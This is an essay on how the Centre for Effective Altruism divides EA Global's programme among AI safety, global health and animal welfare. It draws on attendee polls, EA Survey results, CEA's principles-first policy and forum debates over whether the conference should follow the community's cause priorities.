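CEA doesn't seem to have published a breakdown of EA Global attendees by cause for any year, but one estimate is public. In September 2023 Nick Laing, who was deciding whether to apply for a first EA Global, asked the organisers whether there would be enough people and content relevant to global health. They replied that about 10 percent of attendees at that year's Boston conference would focus on global health and development, and that they aimed to give it about 15 percent of the content, counting workshops, speed meetings and meetups as well as talks. Laing posted the reply under Tom Barnes's *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (2023). Both figures are forecasts, but if they were right, global health had a larger share of the programme than of the attendees.

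An informal poll from the year before gave a similar result. On the first evening of EA Global London 2022, which ran from 15 to 17 April according to the Centre for Effective Altruism, somebody went round a room at the venue asking people which field they were in or, more importantly, wanted to be in. *a quick poll of 105 people at eag on friday evening* (2022) reports that 32 said AI alignment or governance, 15 community building, 10 animal welfare, 10 biological risk or other longtermist work, and 5 global health, longevity or mental health. Another 7 said law or policy, some of whom may have meant AI policy, and 11 didn't know yet.

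AI accounted for 30 percent of the 105 people polled, but only 19 percent of the 21 sessions that a commenter listed from the same conference. The poll covered whoever happened to be in one room, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 points. The poll may also understate AI's share at other EA Globals. CEA has described its Bay Area attendees as especially focused on AI safety, and one commenter on *Reflections on EA & EAG following EAG London* (2024) called London the most near-term-focused conference of the series.

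There seem to be no newer figures. *A reflection on EA Global London* gives the 2025 attendance but doesn't divide it by cause. In its progress report, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2026) says that it held its biggest EA Global without lowering the admissions bar, but not what the extra attendees work on. Somebody used the conference app to count London 2024 attendees by country and found that 55 percent came from outside the UK. The same method might work for a count by cause if attendees list their field in the app.

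### What the wider community prioritises

The EA Survey asks people to rate each cause on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being the top priority. In 2015 global poverty was clearly ahead. AI's average rating has risen steadily since the survey first included it, and by 2024 the two causes were level at the top. Of the roughly 1,850 people who rated the causes that year, about 70 percent called AI a top or near-top priority, and about as many said the same of global health. Some 35 percent made AI a top priority, compared with 30 percent for global health, 21 percent for animal welfare and 15 percent for biosecurity. People rate each cause separately, so one person can give several causes the top rating.

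Respondents to the 2024 survey also said how the movement should divide its resources. On average, they assigned about 37 percent to near-term work on humans, 35 percent to longtermist causes (defined in the question to include global catastrophic risks) and 24 percent to near-term work on animals. People who described themselves as highly or considerably engaged in EA assigned 39 percent to longtermist causes and 30 percent to near-term work on humans. Less engaged people assigned 30 percent to longtermist causes and 46 percent to near-term work on humans.

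Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* found that 42 percent of 1,944 respondents prioritised a different cause from the one they had favoured when they joined. Of those who had changed, 57 percent had moved away from global poverty and 54 percent towards the long-term future and existential risk. Highly engaged people were more likely to have switched. They may have thought harder about the question, or they may have picked up the views of the people around them. People who disagreed may also have left and stopped answering surveys. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and Rethink Charity warned against inferring too strong a link between involvement and priorities. Its models explained at most about 15 percent of the variation in people's answers.

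Neither the 2019 nor the 2024 report compares people who have attended EA Global with people who haven't, and no such comparison turned up elsewhere. The survey's overall results can't substitute for one, because CEA selects applicants partly for how well they understand EA and act on it. Attendees therefore probably resemble the highly engaged respondents more than the rest. Applicants also select themselves. Laing, for example, thought 100 to 150 global health people would be plenty, but would have begun to doubt whether the trip was worthwhile if there had been half as many.

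The survey also measures where respondents think resources should go, and people can want more money spent on malaria without working on it. People who work in global health have plenty of other places to meet. A commenter called lilly pointed out under Barnes's post that EA spent about $400 million on global health in 2021, when total development assistance for health was nearly $70 billion. AI safety developed largely within EA, so people in that field have had more reason to meet at EA's conferences.

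The table compares the programme with both groups. As before, it leaves out everything that belongs to none of the three groups.

| What was divided | AI, other catastrophic risks and longtermist work | Animals | Global health and other near-term human causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources, by survey respondents, 2024 | 36% | 25% | 39% |
| Sessions, London 2022 | 58% | 25% | 17% |
| Main-stage content, 2023 | 64% | 15% | 21% |
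| People polled, London 2022 | 74% | 18% | 9% |

The categories don't match exactly and the London counts are small, but the differences are large. CEA would have had to cut existential risk's share of the programme by more than a third to match the survey, but increase it to match the people in that room. Anyone who wants EA Global to be more representative therefore has to say whom it should represent.

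### Why CEA gives AI the most room

Under Robinson, who took over in February 2024, CEA has a "principles-first" policy. It promotes four principles ahead of any one cause: that helping more people matters more, that people should look for the truth instead of defending their own ideas, that strangers count as much as those close to us, and that limited time and money force choices. Robinson said in his opening talk at London 2024, *Three journeys for effective altruism* (2024), that the committee that hired him had also been open to a chief executive who focused only on AI.

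He argues partly from his own experience. A friend tried for years to interest him in AI safety, without success. He saw it as a delusion of privileged technology workers. He then joined Open Philanthropy because it was looking for ways to do the most good, and changed his mind after long conversations with people who shared his values but not his priorities. He worries that outreach for single causes would miss people like him. In the talk, he also cited a survey in which 73 percent of respondents said EA's ideas had mattered more than any specific cause in getting them involved.

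He was clear that principles-first didn't mean principles-only. *Three journeys for effective altruism* calls it appropriate for AI safety to have the most representation, and says global health, animal welfare and biosecurity should keep a meaningful stake. That August Robinson gave three factors behind CEA's choices between causes:

- **Staff.** In an informal survey in 2023, CEA's staff chose reducing existential risk most often as a key priority, followed by existential risk from AI in particular.
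- **Funders.** Most of CEA's money came from the Open Philanthropy team that works on global catastrophic risks. Robinson thought it would probably be wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare, and CEA also had to show results its funders cared about if it wanted more.
- **Experts.** CEA has deferred to some extent to people who have thought a lot about comparing causes, including senior staff at EA organisations.

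Robinson was ambivalent about the third. CEA lacks deep expertise in comparing causes, so deferring to experts may be suitably humble, but he worried that it created an echo chamber. For example, CEA could justify a focus on existential risk by citing a survey of attendees at the Meta Coordination Forum, a gathering of people in key roles in EA, and then invite more people who work on existential risk to the next forum. He didn't think he had to decide how much weight these experts deserved, because staff and funders also favoured existential risk.

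This is less reassuring because the three factors aren't independent. A funder that cares most about AI and pandemics affects which jobs exist, who takes them and whom CEA consults. Jason, a regular EA Forum commenter, compared CEA to a Center for Medical Studies that gets 80 percent of its money from a group interested only in cardiology. The centre hires cardiologists, steers students towards cardiology and devotes a whole edition of its main conference to the subject. Jason thought this was fine as long as the centre's name didn't imply that it spoke for medicine as a whole.

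The three groups might also agree because the case for AI is strong. But Robinson's factors explain why CEA emphasises AI without showing that it should, and he said he did not yet have a clear view of the right balance. The funding constraint may ease only slowly. CEA has since merged with EA Funds, whose Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, but it plans to raise money through EA Funds for the wider movement, not for its own running costs.

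Robinson rejected the idea that CEA should copy the priorities in community surveys. He argued that this would give everyone's views equal weight, although some people had thought about the question much more than others, and that those views might well change. It would also assume that CEA existed to serve the community. He called the community "CEA's team, not its customers", and said CEA's main goal was to improve the world.

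How much the changes of mind support him depends on why they happened. If people move towards AI because they have studied the arguments, then a survey full of newcomers is a poor guide to what the programme should include. But if they move because CEA and similar groups keep putting AI in front of them, CEA would be deferring to opinions it had helped to produce.

### Does the programme create its own audience?

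Savoie had made a version of this argument about EA Global in 2018. He went only to every second conference, and said many leaders of EA's work on poverty didn't go at all, because there was too little for them and too few people to meet. Each person who stays away makes the next conference less useful to others in that field. After a few years, he wrote, CEA could survey attendees and find that they favoured the dominant cause, but only because people who favoured other causes had stopped coming.

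There is some evidence that this happens. Laing's enquiry shows one person weighing up this decision, and lilly had met global health people at EA Globals who weren't sure they still belonged there. *Reflections on EA & EAG following EAG London* reports that many people at London 2024 had noticed a tension between Robinson's principles-first message and his expectation that AI would remain the leading cause. It also describes unease about how much community-building money went to AI safety, but acknowledges that this came from a selected set of conversations.

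Other evidence counts against a strong version of the argument. CEA planned to give global health more of the Boston programme than its attendance would justify, which would slow the loop. Animal welfare is a harder case for Savoie. Its share of the programme appears to have fallen between 2018 and 2023, yet its rating in the EA Survey kept rising, and by 2024 it was among the highest-rated causes for the first time. So the conference doesn't seem to determine what the wider community thinks, though it could still affect who attends, which was Savoie's main claim.

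A high share of attendees focused on AI doesn't by itself show that the conference gives AI too much attention. The London post originally said that AI safety was clearly no longer neglected within EA, but the remark was withdrawn after replies. One reader had pointed out that if AI alignment deserves as much attention as climate change gets, even a conference entirely about AI wouldn't be enough. The attention the problem gets worldwide matters more than its share of EA Global.

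### Does CEA hold the conference in trust?

The phrase about team and customers annoyed several readers of Robinson's post. Arepo thought it sounded like a way of never answering criticism from the community. AGB pointed out that four of CEA's five programmes, including its events, provided services to community members. Those programmes might aim to improve the world, but a business also serves its customers for the sake of something else. Sarah Cheng, who worked on the EA Forum at CEA, defended the phrase by citing the site's 2023 redesign. She thought it had been the right choice because new users overwhelmingly liked it, although existing users mostly disliked it.

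Habryka, whose organisation runs the discussion site LessWrong, made the stronger claim that CEA owed the community something in return for its power, which it had largely because people saw it as representing them and let it solve their coordination problems. Jason agreed about the Forum and the team that handles complaints, but thought CEA had more discretion over EA Global. He reasoned that anyone could organise a conference, and that CEA might just have run a better one than others had, without promising the community a say in it.

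On this view, the scarce resource that belongs to the community is the few weekends a year when so many of its members are in the same city. Jason thought CEA had a duty to share that resource fairly, for example by cooperating with people who wanted to hold their own events on the same days and letting their guests use the meetings app. In Jason's view, CEA did not also have a duty to match the community's preferences between causes.

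Habryka, who helped found EA Global and run it for roughly its first two years, replied that CEA had leaned heavily on its coordinating role when it set up the series. He said CEA had also taken over an earlier event, the EA Summit, from Leverage, explicitly because both organisations thought the movement needed one central annual conference. Jason said that if CEA wanted to stop running the semi-official gathering, this history might require it to say so openly and give others time to set up a replacement.

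The history does weaken Jason's starting point, and so does the cost of running a competing conference. According to *A reflection on EA Global London*, the net cost of London 2025 was about $850 per attendee, or nearly $1.4 million in total. Few groups could raise that without Open Philanthropy. But even if CEA holds the conference in trust, that doesn't mean the programme should copy a survey. Trustees can use their judgement, provided they explain it and let people see the results. CEA has explained its reasoning fairly openly, but without regular figures on sessions and attendees, the results are hard to check.

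### Separate conferences for separate causes

Another option is to hold separate conferences for different causes. In March 2023 Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy set up a group to discuss whether the movement should put more of its outreach into individual causes. *Update on cause area focus working group* (2023) reports the anonymous answers of the group's eight members. Three agreed that CEA should replace EA Globals with conferences on specific causes, and five disagreed. All eight wanted CEA to turn one of its three annual conferences into one on existential risk or AI, mostly to learn from trying it. None wanted CEA to stop running EA Globals altogether, so the three who favoured replacing them apparently still preferred a general conference to none.

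The vote is weak evidence of what the movement wanted. The group's eight members, half of whom worked at Open Philanthropy, gave quick guesses after two meetings. Readers complained that nobody represented animal welfare and that the group had too many current or former trustees and executives of Effective Ventures, CEA's parent organisation. Laing questioned whether a funder should lead such a discussion, but liked the idea of an AI conference because the other conferences might then have a higher proportion of people working on other things.

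MacAskill had argued for separation on a larger scale. In a comment quoted under Barnes's post, he said AI safety was now big enough to have its own movement, and worried that it would otherwise "end up eating EA". He still wanted more resources for AI safety, but was concerned that EA would lose its ability to ask which problem mattered most, and would be badly placed if the case for AI turned out to be wrong. Separation might help AI safety too. David Nash met someone at London 2023 who hadn't known EA Global covered the subject until after taking part in an AI safety fellowship.

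Robinson gave the main argument for staying together, which is that people in different causes learn from each other. AI safety advocates had asked animal welfare campaigners how to press companies into adopting voluntary standards, and he doubted they would have met without EA. This is a good example, but it doesn't show how often such exchanges happen or whether they need a general conference.

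Narrowing CEA's 2024 Bay Area conference to catastrophic risks seems to have made very little difference to attendees, so it didn't settle whether the programme should follow their priorities. According to the *Review of EA Global Bay Area 2024 (Global Catastrophic Risks)*, attendees reported an average of 4.15 connections likely to help their work, against 4.09 across the three conferences of 2023. They were also about as likely to recommend the event.

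### The argument since 2025

In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AI. Robinson's chief of staff agreed that reducing AI risk was critically important, but replied that CEA would stay principles-first and might fill some of the gaps left by 80,000 Hours. He wrote that CEA existed to serve the world, not the EA community itself. The decision by 80,000 Hours fits Robinson's 2024 defence of his own policy, which was partly that different organisations should take different approaches. 80,000 Hours already ranked existential risks as the most pressing problems, with AI first, as its web director had explained under *Update on cause area focus working group*. But people in other causes may now get even less from 80,000 Hours, which would make general events such as EA Global more important to them.

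In May 2026, a former CEA employee criticised the policy on different grounds. hbesceli (2026), in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, supported putting principles first but argued that CEA wasn't really doing it, because it measured success by growth and by how many people moved into careers it considered valuable. When hbesceli ran CEA's grants for local groups between 2018 and 2021, the main evidence for renewing a grant was that members had found potentially high-impact jobs. Organisers who gave career advice therefore had a reason to push people towards conclusions CEA already held.

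hbesceli also thought the movement filtered people out. Those who accept EA's principles but not its usual conclusions feel less at home, look like weaker candidates and drift away, and recruiting for engagement speeds this up. EA Global's principles-based admissions push against the problem, but assessors can easily mistake the right employer and the right vocabulary for an understanding of the principles. If this is correct, evening out the sessions wouldn't fix the conference, because much of the selection happens before anybody applies.

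The post relied heavily on personal impressions and an old Twitter poll, as commenters pointed out. Tristan Katz compared community builders to science teachers, who explain what their field has learned while encouraging students to question it, and saw no problem with guiding people into AI safety careers. Another commenter asked whether EA's answers deserved as much confidence as cell biology. Katz conceded that they didn't, and suggested economics or conservation biology as a closer comparison. Arden Koehler, who had long been in EA, agreed that it felt less like an open question than before. She thought this was reasonable if powerful AI might arrive soon, since there would be less time for debate.

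Jessica McCurdy, who leads CEA's work on growth, replied to hbesceli that a question nobody acts on doesn't help anyone. She also asked for any data showing that CEA's actions were damaging the community's health. In 2023, lilly had proposed a suitable test for EA Global, which was to check whether people interested in global health rate the conference lower than others do and are less likely to return. CEA could run this test using its applications and feedback surveys, but no result appears to be public.
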